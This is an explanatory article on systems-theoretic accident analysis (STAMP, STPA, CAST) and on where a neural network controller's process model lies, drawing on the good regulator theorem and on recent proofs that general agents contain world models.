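# What a neural network's process model is in systems-theoretic accident analysis

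## Process models in accident analysis

Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for complex systems that depend heavily on software. In STAMP, a system stays safe while people, machines and organisations keep its behaviour within set limits, and accidents result from inadequate control. Older theories look instead for a part that broke and follow the chain of events from there. Control is very often inadequate because a controller, such as a pilot or a computer, acts on an outdated picture of the situation. Leveson calls the picture a controller acts on its process model.

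In ordinary software, an investigator can usually find the process model by reading the code. Many vehicles and other machines now rely on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is much harder to say what the process model is in such a system and where an investigator should look for it.

### Safety as a control problem

Traditional safety engineering assumes that accidents are caused by component failures, so a system with reliable components is safe. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) accepts that this held for fairly simple electromechanical systems, but argues that it misses a growing class of accidents in which every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give a harmless example in their handbook for practitioners. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled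 any car that moved while its engine was off. Although no part of any car had failed, the device disabled the cars when they were carried on Washington State ferries, and they were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

STAMP describes such systems as control loops. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it, usually through sensors. The controller includes a process model, which is its information about the process, and a control algorithm, which is the rule it uses to turn that information and its other inputs into control actions. For a human controller, procedures and training serve as the algorithm. Control loops can also be layered. On an airliner, a computer controls the wheel brakes, the crew controls the computer, and air traffic control directs the crew. Controllers at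 the higher levels need process models as much as those at the lower levels do. Leveson gives the example of an oil refinery manager, who cannot make sound decisions without current information about how well the staff maintain the safety equipment.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) distinguishes two methods for applying the theory: System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used to find inadequate control in a design, and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), which is used to find the causes of a loss that has already happened. An STPA team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. It then draws the control structure, identifies which control actions could be unsafe, and writes scenarios that explain how each could occur. A CAST investigation starts from the events closest to the loss and works upward,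 through the physical process to the higher levels of control. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn investigators about "root cause seduction", the comfort of finding one operator error or technical fault and stopping there.

Process models are useful in CAST because they explain actions that look foolish afterwards. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson revisits the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. While restarting the plant, the operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot and did not respond to the alarms. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly because no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they also assumed that ethylbenzene, the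 liquid they were heating, would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

Both methods are based on the unsafe control action, a control action that leads to a hazard in a stated context. There are four kinds, and Leveson and Thomas say this list is provably complete. Their running example is an airliner's autobrake, a function of the brake control unit that applies the wheel brakes automatically after a landing or an abandoned take-off.

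1. The controller does not give an action that safety requires. The autobrake gives no brake command as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing, although the crew has armed it.
2. The controller gives an action that is unsafe in the circumstances. The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order. The autobrake waits too long after touchdown.
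4. The controller stops an action too soon or holds it too long. The autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The handbook says that the context of an unsafe control action must state the real condition of the process ("during a normal take-off"), not what the controller registered ("when it wrongly registers a landing"). What the controller registered is part of the explanation, and the analyst has to establish it separately.

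### What a process model contains

Leveson takes from control theory the premise that any controller needs a model of what it controls. She says this process model must contain the required relations among the system's variables, the current values of those variables, and the ways the process can change state. These kinds of information are the same whether the model is logic in a machine or a person's mental model.

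A thermostat has about the simplest process model. It holds the current room temperature, the setpoint (the chosen temperature), and perhaps a little about how heating moves the room towards the setpoint. If the stored temperature is below the setpoint, the thermostat switches the heating on. A sensor reports the rising temperature, the thermostat updates the stored value, and the heating goes off at the setpoint. If somebody puts a lamp beside the sensor, the stored value might climb to 21 degrees while the room is at 15, and the heating would stay off. Nothing in the thermostat has broken and its rule is still good, but the stored temperature no longer matches the room. A mismatch like this is a process-model flaw when it helps to explain an unsafe control action.

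The loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 has the same structure, with much greater consequences. The spacecraft was meant to descend on its engines and shut them down when sensors in its three legs detected contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the jolt produced a brief signal that looked like a touchdown, and the software stored it. At about 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals and cut the engines because of the stored one. The lander fell to the ground, hitting it at roughly 22 metres per second, about nine times its intended landing speed. No data came back from the descent, so this is the most probable cause, not an observed one.

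Thomas traces the accident through the control loop. The feedback indicated touchdown while the spacecraft was still in the air, so the process model represented the spacecraft as being on the ground. The unsafe control action was the command to disable the thrusters before landing, and the loss was the crash. According to Thomas, every component performed exactly as designed. The leg sensors were within specification, and Leveson and Thomas report that the software requirements did not mention the false signals, although engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced them.

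Tom Young, who led an independent review of NASA's Mars programme after the loss, was less forgiving. Spaceflight Now quotes him as blaming "inadequate software design and systems tests" and saying that the software should have screened out spurious signals. His account differs from the earlier one on where the fault lay, but both give the same description of what the software had stored and how that differed from the facts, which is the part a process-model finding needs. Young's account also adds a second control loop, in which the engineers at Lockheed Martin, the builder, were controllers of a development process and lacked feedback. Before launch they tested the landing gear at full scale, but with the touchdown sensors wrongly wired, so unfolding the legs produced no signal.

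### How a process model goes wrong

Leveson and Thomas name an inadequate process model as one of four sources of unsafe control actions. The other three are a physical failure of the controller, as when the brake control unit loses power during landing, an inadequate control algorithm, and an unsafe input from another controller. An inadequate algorithm is easy to confuse with an inadequate process model, but one of the handbook's examples shows the difference. The braking system malfunctions and the crew receives a fault indication, but they leave the brake control unit switched on because the operating procedures do not say to switch it off. This is a flaw in the algorithm because the crew had the right information but a deficient rule for using it.

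The handbook then gives four ways a controller can end up with an inadequate process model, all of which concern feedback or other information that the controller should have. The examples in the table come from the handbook and Leveson's book.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller receives wrong feedback | Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors signalled a touchdown during the descent |
| The controller receives correct feedback and misinterprets or ignores it | On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the attitude control software read an error message as flight data |
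| The feedback comes late or never arrives | An autobrake receives no touchdown indication because the wheels are hydroplaning on a wet runway |
| The necessary feedback does not exist | Near Cali in Colombia, a Boeing 757 crew searched for a waypoint that lay behind the aircraft, and the cockpit displays omitted waypoints once the aircraft had passed them |

The handbook describes an autobrake scenario in detail. The crew has armed the system, and the aircraft is rolling down the runway after touchdown. The wheels begin to skid, and the anti-skid function pulses the brakes. During the pulsing, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero. The brake control unit treats zero wheel speed as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, so it gives no brake command and the aircraft decelerates too little. The unsafe control action is the missing brake command during the landing roll, and the process-model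 flaw is the entry "stopped" for an aircraft that is still moving fast.

Leveson and Thomas classify this as correct feedback that the controller interprets wrongly. The signal was right about the wheels, but the controller drew the wrong conclusion about the aircraft. A few paragraphs later, in a list of sensor problems, the same handbook describes zero wheel speed from locked wheels on a moving aircraft as information that is correct but misleading. Much the same physical event can therefore be classified in two ways. An analyst who attributes it to interpretation will probably recommend better logic, such as requiring the reading to stay at zero for some time. One who attributes it to the choice of sensor will recommend a second source, such as the inertial unit, which measures the aircraft's own motion. Neither classification is wrong, but an accident report should state which one it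 uses and why.

A controller unavoidably has to infer some of the state of the process it controls from measurements. Leveson gives the example of TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions and calculates the distance to another aircraft from the time a radio message takes to go there and back. Its control law refers to true positions, but TCAS has only measurements, which may be late or inaccurate. The mapping from measurements to positions can be flawed even when every instrument works.

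The four routes describe how a model can come to differ from the process through its feedback. They also leave out a possibility that Leveson lists first in the 2011 book: the model that the designers built into the system, or that training gave to a human controller, may be wrong from the beginning. The 2026 paper includes this possibility too, with poor training as the example for people and software flaws as the example for automation. An analyst who uses only the handbook's four routes could miss it, which would be a serious omission for a controller shaped almost entirely by training.

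### Where software keeps its process model

Leveson writes in the 2026 paper that software's process model may be in the variables the algorithm uses to decide on control actions. A variable is a named place in a computer's memory that holds a value. The lander's program had one that recorded whether a leg had touched the ground, and a brake control unit might have one for whether the aircraft has stopped. An investigator can therefore examine the process model fairly directly. The variable's name and the code that uses it show what the value stands for. If the system kept a log, the investigator can read the value at the moment of the control action and compare it with what was really happening.

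Even in conventional software, some parts of a process model take a less convenient form. A Titan/Centaur launcher failed to put a Milstar military satellite into its proper orbit because of a typing error on a load tape, a file of constants that engineers prepare before a flight. Leveson counts the information on that tape as essentially part of the attitude control software's process model. The data was wrong before launch and did not change in flight.

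A footnote in the handbook goes a step further. It concerns the PID controller, a very common device that computes its output u from an error e, the gap between the desired and the measured value:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers tune the constants Kp, Ki and Kd until the controller suits the process. Leveson and Thomas treat these terms as part of the process model and call them "beliefs" about the dynamics of the process. But no constant in the formula stands for the weight of a vehicle or the grip of its tyres. The constants suit a vehicle that responds in a certain way, and they may suit it badly when it is loaded with three tonnes of gravel. The model is already implicit here, but an engineer can still reason about it, because there are only three constants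 and a well-understood theory of what each one does.

### Neural networks as controllers and as sensors

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The input is itself a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. The calculation passes through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. With two inputs and a common choice of function, a unit computes

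a = max(0, w1 · x1 + w2 · x2 + b)

where x1 and x2 are the inputs, w1 and w2 the weights and b the constant. If the weights are 0.5 and −1 and the constant is 0.2, the inputs 2 and 1 give 0.2. The inputs 1 and 2 give −1.3, which the function replaces with zero. The result is the activation of the unit, and it becomes an input to units in the next layer. The last layer delivers the output. Networks in practical use may have millions or billions of weights.

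A training program sets the network's weights automatically. Developers collect training data, often examples paired with the desired output, such as street images in which people have marked every pedestrian. The program runs the network on these examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Some networks learn instead by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with a score in place of the correct answers. In both cases, developers define much of the network's intended behavior through the training data or the simulator, whereas for ordinary software they would define it in a written specification.

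Developers usually freeze the weights after training, so the system uses the same weights for every image it processes on the road. The activations differ for each input and last only as long as the calculation needs them. A log of the outputs therefore does not preserve the activations, but an investigator who has the weights and the exact input can normally recompute them.

A neural network can do different jobs in a control loop. A perception network turns sensor data into estimates, such as that a cyclist is 14 metres ahead and moving left. Conventional code then typically stores these estimates, tracks them over time and decides whether to brake. A policy network turns observations, such as camera images, into control actions, such as a steering angle and a braking force. It doesn't produce a list of cyclists in between unless the developers designed it to. Some systems mix the two designs,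 for instance by training one network to both steer and report objects.

A control structure diagram alone will not show the difference. Thomas's diagram for a self-driving test car shows all of the autonomous driving software, Baidu's Apollo 2.0, as one box, alongside others for the safety drivers, the sensors and the vehicle. That is a sensible level of detail for a first analysis, and analysts using the method are meant to add more later. When they examine conventional code, or code that receives a perception network's output, they find variables. The entry for a cyclist, for example, has a name and a value, which an investigator can compare with what was on the street at the time.

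A policy network consists of weights and activations. If Leveson's definition carries over, the current values of the process would presumably be somewhere in the activations, and the relations among variables and the ways the process can change would be in the weights. But training rewarded the network only for its outputs, so it didn't need to represent "cyclist ahead" in a single unit, and no unit is labeled. The information may be spread over thousands of activations that also serve other purposes. It may also be missing altogether, if the network learned to slow down for something that usually accompanies cyclists, such as a painted lane.

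Suppose a car controlled by a policy network hits a cyclist without braking. The unsafe control action is the failure to brake with a cyclist in the car's path. Following the handbook, the investigator then looks for the cause. If the network represented the cyclist and its weights still produced no braking, the finding resembles an inadequate control algorithm. If it represented a clear road, the finding is an inadequate process model. With the autobrake, an engineer could tell which finding applied by reading one variable. In the policy network, the same weights serve as both the model and the algorithm, and the investigator may have every number in the calculation without any single number that records the cyclist.

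## Whether a controller must contain a model of what it controls

An investigator who searches a policy network for a record of the cyclist assumes that the network has a process model. Leveson's theory seems to justify this assumption, because it makes a model one of the conditions for control. Since 1970, researchers have published several proofs that a good controller must be a model or have one. But "model" means quite different things in these proofs, and the strongest results do not apply to a simple controller that only reacts to its sensors.

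### Four conditions for control

Leveson lists four conditions for controlling a process:

1. Goal: the controller has one or more goals, such as keeping a setpoint.
2. Action: the controller can affect the state of the process.
3. Model: the controller must "be (or contain)" a model of the process.
4. Observability: the controller can find out what state the process is in.

In one example, a controller sets a cellar pump to on or off every minute. Groundwater collects in a pit under the floor, and a float switch reports whether the level is low or high. Running the pump at a low level burns it out, and leaving it off at a high level floods the cellar. The table describes the whole process.

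| Level now | Pump | Outcome | Level a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Off | Safe | High with probability 0.7, otherwise low |
| Low | On | Damage | Low |
| High | Off | Damage | High |
| High | On | Safe | Low with probability 0.7, otherwise high |

The controller is a lookup table with two entries, which switch the pump off when the level is low and on when the level is high. It has a goal, a way to act and a way to observe. Whether it meets the model condition depends on the words "be (or contain)".

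A controller can be a model of its process in roughly the way that a key is a model of its lock. The key's shape corresponds to the lock's, but no part of the key describes the lock. A controller contains a model only if some part of it carries information about the process and the rest of the controller uses that part. Leveson's explanation of the condition fits this second reading better, since it requires the controller to know the current state and estimate the effects of its actions. In one of her examples, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring thinking the car deck doors were shut.

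A finding that a process model was flawed also relies on the second reading, because something must have held the wrong value. A neural network could satisfy the first reading but not the second.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from two cyberneticians, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System*. The full title continues "must be a model of that system". They describe regulation with five sets:

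| Set | Meaning | In the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| D | Disturbances | Rain and seepage |
| S | Events in the system to be regulated | Level low or high |
| R | Events in the regulator | Pump off or on |
| Z | Possible outcomes | Safe or damage |
| G | The good outcomes within Z | Safe |

A function ψ gives the outcome for every combination of a regulator event and a system event. In the cellar, ψ(on, high) is "safe" and ψ(on, low) is "damage".

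One might expect success to mean that the outcome always falls in G. Conant and Ashby start from that definition but then choose a different one for the theorem. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over all outcomes z. The entropy is 0 if one outcome is certain and 1 bit if there are only two possible outcomes and they are equally likely.

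Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its events by a mapping h: S → R, which means it has exactly one response to each state of the system.

The proof takes the frequencies of the system's states as given and describes a regulator by the probabilities p(R|S) with which it responds to each state. If an optimal regulator used two responses in the same state and they led to different outcomes, it could lower the outcome entropy H(Z) by shifting some probability towards the response that makes the outcome distribution more uneven. An optimal regulator can't lower the entropy further, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore keep one of them and drop the others without changing H(Z). Doing this for every state leaves one response per state, which is the mapping h.

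The cellar example illustrates the first step. Suppose the low and high levels each occur half the time, and the controller always acts correctly at the low level but fails to run the pump in one of every ten minutes at the high level. The probability of damage is then 0.05, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If the controller always runs the pump at the high level, the entropy falls to 0.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. "Model" here means only that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state. The proof does not require the regulator to store that state, predict the next one or represent how the system works. Conant and Ashby remark that there are so many definitions of isomorphism that one could seemingly "make practically any assertion one likes" true by adjusting the definitions. They also state that some optimal regulators may not be models, and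 describe these as unnecessarily complex.

### Objections to the theorem

With two levels and two pump settings, there are only four possible lookup tables. The entropies are again calculated assuming that each level occurs half the time.

| Response at low | Response at high | Outcomes | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Always safe | 0 |
| On | Off | Always damage | 0 |
| Off | Off | Safe at low, damage at high | 1 bit |
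| On | On | Damage at low, safe at high | 1 bit |

The table that causes damage every minute is as "optimal" as the correct one, because its outcomes are just as predictable. If an analyst recorded a flood and a burnt-out pump as separate outcomes, the harmful table's outcomes would have an entropy of 1 bit, and it would no longer count as optimal. Whether a controller is optimal therefore depends partly on how the analyst groups outcomes.

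John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises other objections in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), where he calls the original paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. One of his complaints is that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the true state S. A regulator that is given the state does not have to reconstruct it, so it is unsurprising that its response depends on the state. Real controllers have only sensor readings. Wentworth does not consider the entropy criterion a serious problem, because one can define an outcome variable so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising expected utility, but he concedes that the original proof does not work with that construction.

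The mapping may also be constant. If running the pump when the water was low did no harm, a pump with no float switch, wired permanently on, would keep the cellar safe. It would then be an optimal regulator and, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a model of the pit. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

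The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is a narrower result from control engineering that does identify a part inside the controller. Roughly, a controller that must completely cancel a persistent disturbance, even when the process's parameters drift a little, has to include a component that can generate the same kind of disturbance. For a constant push, like a steady crosswind on a vehicle, that component is an integrator, the Ki term of the PID controller. The component models the disturbance, and its presence does not imply that the controller also models everything else it acts on.

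### When a controller has to store a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. He first replaces the true state S with an observation X, such as an unreliable sensor reading. The posterior, P(S|X), is the probability of each state given that observation. Wentworth shows that the simplest regulator that maximises expected utility behaves as if it calculated the posterior from X and then chose its response using only the posterior. This result still describes only behaviour, because a regulator could produce the same responses without ever calculating a probability.

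The second step requires the regulator to store information. It first receives X, keeps a summary M, and loses access to X. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and it must act using only M and Y.

Suppose a cellar controller gets one unreliable reading in the evening and, depending on the reading, the probability that the water level is high is 0.05, 0.3 or 0.8. Later, the owner sends one of two instructions. In the first, a flood counts as nine times as bad as a burnt-out pump, so the controller should run the pump if the probability exceeds 0.1. In the second, the two are equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5.

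| Probability that the level is high | If a flood is nine times as costly | If the losses are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Off | Off |
| 0.3 | On | Off |
| 0.8 | On | On |

Each row needs a different pair of responses, so the controller must store something different for each of the three probabilities. If the owner only sent the second instruction, the controller could store the same thing for 0.05 and 0.3. Wentworth proves more generally that if every difference between posteriors changes the best action in at least one possible task, and M holds no more information than it needs, then M corresponds one to one with the posterior.

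This is a model in a much stronger sense, because a stored quantity represents what the controller's observations imply about the process. The encoding is arbitrary, however, so the three cases could be stored as the numbers 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8, or as three patterns of activation with no obvious order.

The theorem also assumes that the controller is optimal, stores as little information as possible and faces a sufficiently rich set of tasks. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and large ones have plenty of room for information they don't need. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth says that applying the result to a particular network would take careful work to match the network's parts to the theorem's variables. Even so, the reasoning suggests that we should expect a stored model when the controller receives information before it receives any signal of what that information will be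 needed for.

A different repair changes what it means to have a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, treat a controller and its environment as two coupled machines. An observer chooses which of their joint states count as good. The controller is a good regulator if the good states include a non-empty set that the coupled system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the controller's internal states as "beliefs" about the environment that change consistently as sensor readings arrive.

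The theorem covers every good regulator, but the beliefs an observer attributes to it may be trivial. If the pump is wired permanently on in a cellar where this is harmless, the observer could attribute to it only the belief that the level is low or high, which excludes nothing. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the controller, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system. An investigator cannot use such an interpretation alone as evidence that a network stored information about a cyclist.

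### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent, meaning anything that selects actions in an environment, must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Researchers often use the term much more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.

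Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent observes the state fully and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of steps in a fixed order, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the depth of the goal.
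- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. A competent robot attempts the repair when it is likely to succeed and otherwise looks for an engineer, so its choice reveals something about the relative chances of the two options. The proof turns this into a procedure for measuring such chances from the agent's actions alone.

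The cellar meets the assumptions about the environment, so an investigator can follow the procedure there. Suppose the cellar has a more capable controller that accepts goals, and the investigator wants to recover the probability p that the level falls from high to low when the pump runs. The true value of p is 0.7.

1. The investigator sets a goal that involves ten trials. In each trial, the agent waits for a high level and runs the pump for a minute.
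2. The goal offers two alternatives. The agent can begin by switching the pump on, and then succeeds if the level falls in at most k of the ten trials. Or it can begin by leaving the pump off, and then succeeds if the level falls in more than k trials.
3. The agent cannot influence how many trials end with a low level. It can only choose the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it has chosen.
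4. The investigator repeats the question for different values of k and finds where the first action changes.

With p = 0.7, the chance of at most six falls in ten trials is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so a perfect agent begins with "off" for every k up to 6 and with "on" from 7 upwards. The change at 7 gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could only make its first change to "on" at 6, 7 or 8, so its estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

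For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trial has two steps and there is one opening action, so ten trials correspond to a depth of 21. At that depth, the error for a perfect agent with p = 0.7 is at most about 0.14. With 100 trials and a failure rate of 0.1, it is at most about 0.05. For any fixed failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the agent's goals get deeper.

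The bound is much less informative for rare events. With the same 100 trials and failure rate, the estimated probability of a transition whose true probability is 0.01 can be off by slightly more than 0.01, so an agent could meet the competence requirement even if its policy treated that transition as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn low-probability transitions. Those transitions are often the ones that matter in an accident, such as a brake failing to respond once in a hundred attempts.

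Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and deep goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals. But these agents already had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, not whether an ordinary policy network would develop one.

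### Why short-sighted agents are an exception

At a depth of 1, the denominator in the error bound is zero, so the bound places no limit on the error. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent, whose goals all concern the state immediately after its next action, need not have learned any transition probabilities even if it is optimal. The missing limit is therefore not just a weakness of the first proof.

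Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. If the level is high and the goal is a low level one minute later, "on" is the right choice whether it works 70 percent or 7 percent of the time. The proof uses the extreme case where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can infer the probabilities from the choices.

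With longer sequences of goals, the agent has to compare the odds of different routes, so its success depends on how large the probabilities are and not only on their order.

### Replies and extensions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions that matter most for real machines, full observation and a deterministic policy. The result requires a failure rate below one half. It holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals in the proof still refer to the true states. The best policy for these goals moves mostly at random, and the agent needs only the odds to choose its first action. Cifuentes notes that an agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that could not tell any states apart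 could be optimal without encoding any dynamics.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the requirement of competence on every goal with competence on average, and also allows random policies. According to the paper, the probabilities that can be recovered describe what happens if the agent takes an action, but in general they do not determine what would have happened in a particular past case. Accident investigators often need to know what would have happened, for example whether earlier braking would have prevented a specific collision.

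Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the original theorem more directly in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that, for any chosen failure rate, an imperfect deterministic policy that looks only at the current state will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. It is therefore unrealistic to assume competence across all goals of unlimited depth. In their view, general agents succeed in some parts of their environment and may have a completely wrong model of others.

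Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For a certified transition, their bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ ( 1/(2(n + 1)) + δp(1 − p) ) / (1 − 2δ)

With p = 0.7, n = 10 and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives about 0.08. The procedure needs the true probability as an input because it checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. Lu and colleagues prove that, outside the certified transitions, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real dynamics by a non-trivial amount. An accident analyst therefore needs to know whether the transition that led to the accident was certified.

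*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that a controller does not always need to identify the state, because uncertainty about it need not reduce performance. If two states look the same and require the same action, the controller loses nothing by treating them alike. If they require different actions and a mistake would substantially reduce performance, some loss is unavoidable however good the internal representation is. An emergency braking network might therefore make no distinction between a cyclist and a pedestrian and still brake correctly for both. The lack of a separate "cyclist" entry would not by itself be a process-model flaw.

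### The lookup table on both readings

The original cellar controller is a model of the pit in Conant and Ashby's sense because it assigns one response to each level, and the correspondence is even one to one. One can check whether it also contains a model by looking for the kinds of information Leveson requires, such as how the process changes and what its current values are.

The table does not contain the dynamics. If the owner installs a weaker pump, which lowers the level with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.7, the correct table still has the same two entries, so nobody could learn from it which pump is installed. The procedure of Richens and colleagues would not help. The table ignores goals, so at a high level it begins with "on" for every k, and the procedure returns an estimate of 0. If the test starts at a low level, the table always begins with "off" and the estimate is 1. Both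 estimates are meaningless because the controller does not meet the theorem's assumptions, but an incautious investigator might report either as the controller's model.

The current level is less clear-cut. The controller has no memory, so its only information about the level is the signal from the float switch. If the float sticks in the low position while the water rises, the controller leaves the pump off and the cellar floods. An analyst could write that the process model registered "low" when the level was high. This would be consistent with STAMP, but would add nothing to saying that the controller received wrong feedback.

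The finding would be more informative if the controller stored the last reading and kept using it after the switch failed. The stored value would then be part of the explanation, and the analyst could recommend that the controller discard old readings.

### What an analyst may assume in advance

If a network is a narrow controller that reacts to its current inputs, an analyst can assume very little about it before examining it. A network that has only learned to brake when something appears close ahead may be a more complicated version of the cellar table. Leveson's model condition does not show that such a network stores an obstacle's position or predicts where the obstacle will go. The analyst can still test which situations lead to the same action. If the network responds identically to an empty road and a road with a cyclist, it fails to make a distinction that safety requires. The analyst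 can establish this without claiming that the network represented the road as empty.

The case for a world model is much stronger when an agent has achieved many different multi-step goals. Its policy then probably encodes approximate dynamics, at least for the common transitions those goals depend on. An analyst should therefore presume a world model more readily in a robot that can carry out a wide range of household instructions than in a vehicle that only follows a lane. This presumption should rest on demonstrated performance, not on the network's size or a developer's description of it as "general".

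Even for a capable agent, this presumption covers only part of what Leveson means by a process model. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns how the environment changes and assumes that the agent already observes the current state. Mars Polar Lander was lost because its controller had a wrong value for the current state, and a controller with perfect knowledge of the dynamics could make the same mistake. Richens and colleagues also caution that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

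The theorems allow an accurate model to be inferred from an agent's success, but an accident investigator is studying a failure. The investigator can't conclude from the agent's good record in other situations that its model was right about the transition involved in the accident, or from the failure alone that the model was wrong, since the agent may have encoded the dynamics correctly and chosen a bad action. To distinguish a wrong model from a bad choice, the investigator needs evidence from the particular case, either from controlled changes to the input or from the network's activations.

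## Perception networks and misclassification

In a typical automated vehicle, a perception network's estimates go into an object list, which a software planner uses to choose the vehicle's path and speed. If the system logged the list, an investigator can find a wrong entry more easily than an error inside a policy network. It is less clear where the perception network belongs in the control loop and whether every wrong label counts as a process-model flaw.

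### Where to draw the network

Suppose a camera captures a clear image of a pedestrian, but the network labels the pedestrian "vehicle" and the planner does not brake. An analyst could draw the network as part of the sensor, as the part of the controller that updates the process model, or as a separate controller.

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) analyzes a fully automated vehicle and groups perception with the sensors under the heading "Sense". The driving computer receives feedback from the sensors and sends commands to the motion control. One safety constraint in the analysis is that the vehicle must receive correct data at all times while driving on a road.

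An analyst who treats the network as a sensor asks when it gives wrong readings and whether a second sensor could reveal them, as with any instrument. But this approach doesn't distinguish a poor image from a good image that the network mislabeled. An analyst who records only that "the sensor gave wrong data" might recommend a better camera, even though the same network could still misclassify the pedestrian in a sharper image.

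Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, divides the controller more finely, adding a separate step between the feedback and the process model. This step, called interpretation, updates the model. A perception network fits it well, since the image is the feedback and the label is an interpretation of the image.

Thomas also separates scenarios in which the controller's input correctly showed the situation from those in which the input was inadequate. The mislabelled pedestrian is a case of adequate input if the network is inside the controller, because the image was clear, but of inadequate input if the network is part of the sensor. A pedestrian whom the camera could not capture in the dark is a case of inadequate input either way.

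In the interpretation step, an update may never happen, leaving a default value in place. An update may also be incorrect, early or late, or the updating may stop too soon. The timing errors matter for perception because the network updates its labels many times a second, and a single image cannot show that a label flickers or arrives late.

The idea of a separate controller comes from research that analyses the inside of networks. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components and found that all of them treated the component as a single unit. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the layers of a network and for the developers who train it. They demonstrate it on an emergency braking system whose network directly selects the braking action. The unsafe control actions they identify include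 a poorly chosen setting in a layer that extracts image features and an incomplete reward function (the formula that scores the network's behaviour during training).

This helps an analyst trace a wrong output back to a decision that somebody could have made differently. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower and more complex than ordinary STPA. It also uses the term "control action" loosely, since a layer's setting is a fixed design choice rather than a command. A label that only goes into an object list isn't a command either.

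Some perception outputs are close to commands. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, discuss a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception software determines whether a road is suitable. If it misclassifies an unsuitable road as suitable, the feature may engage while the driver still needs to steer. Because the output permits the feature to engage, an analyst can reasonably examine it as a control action.

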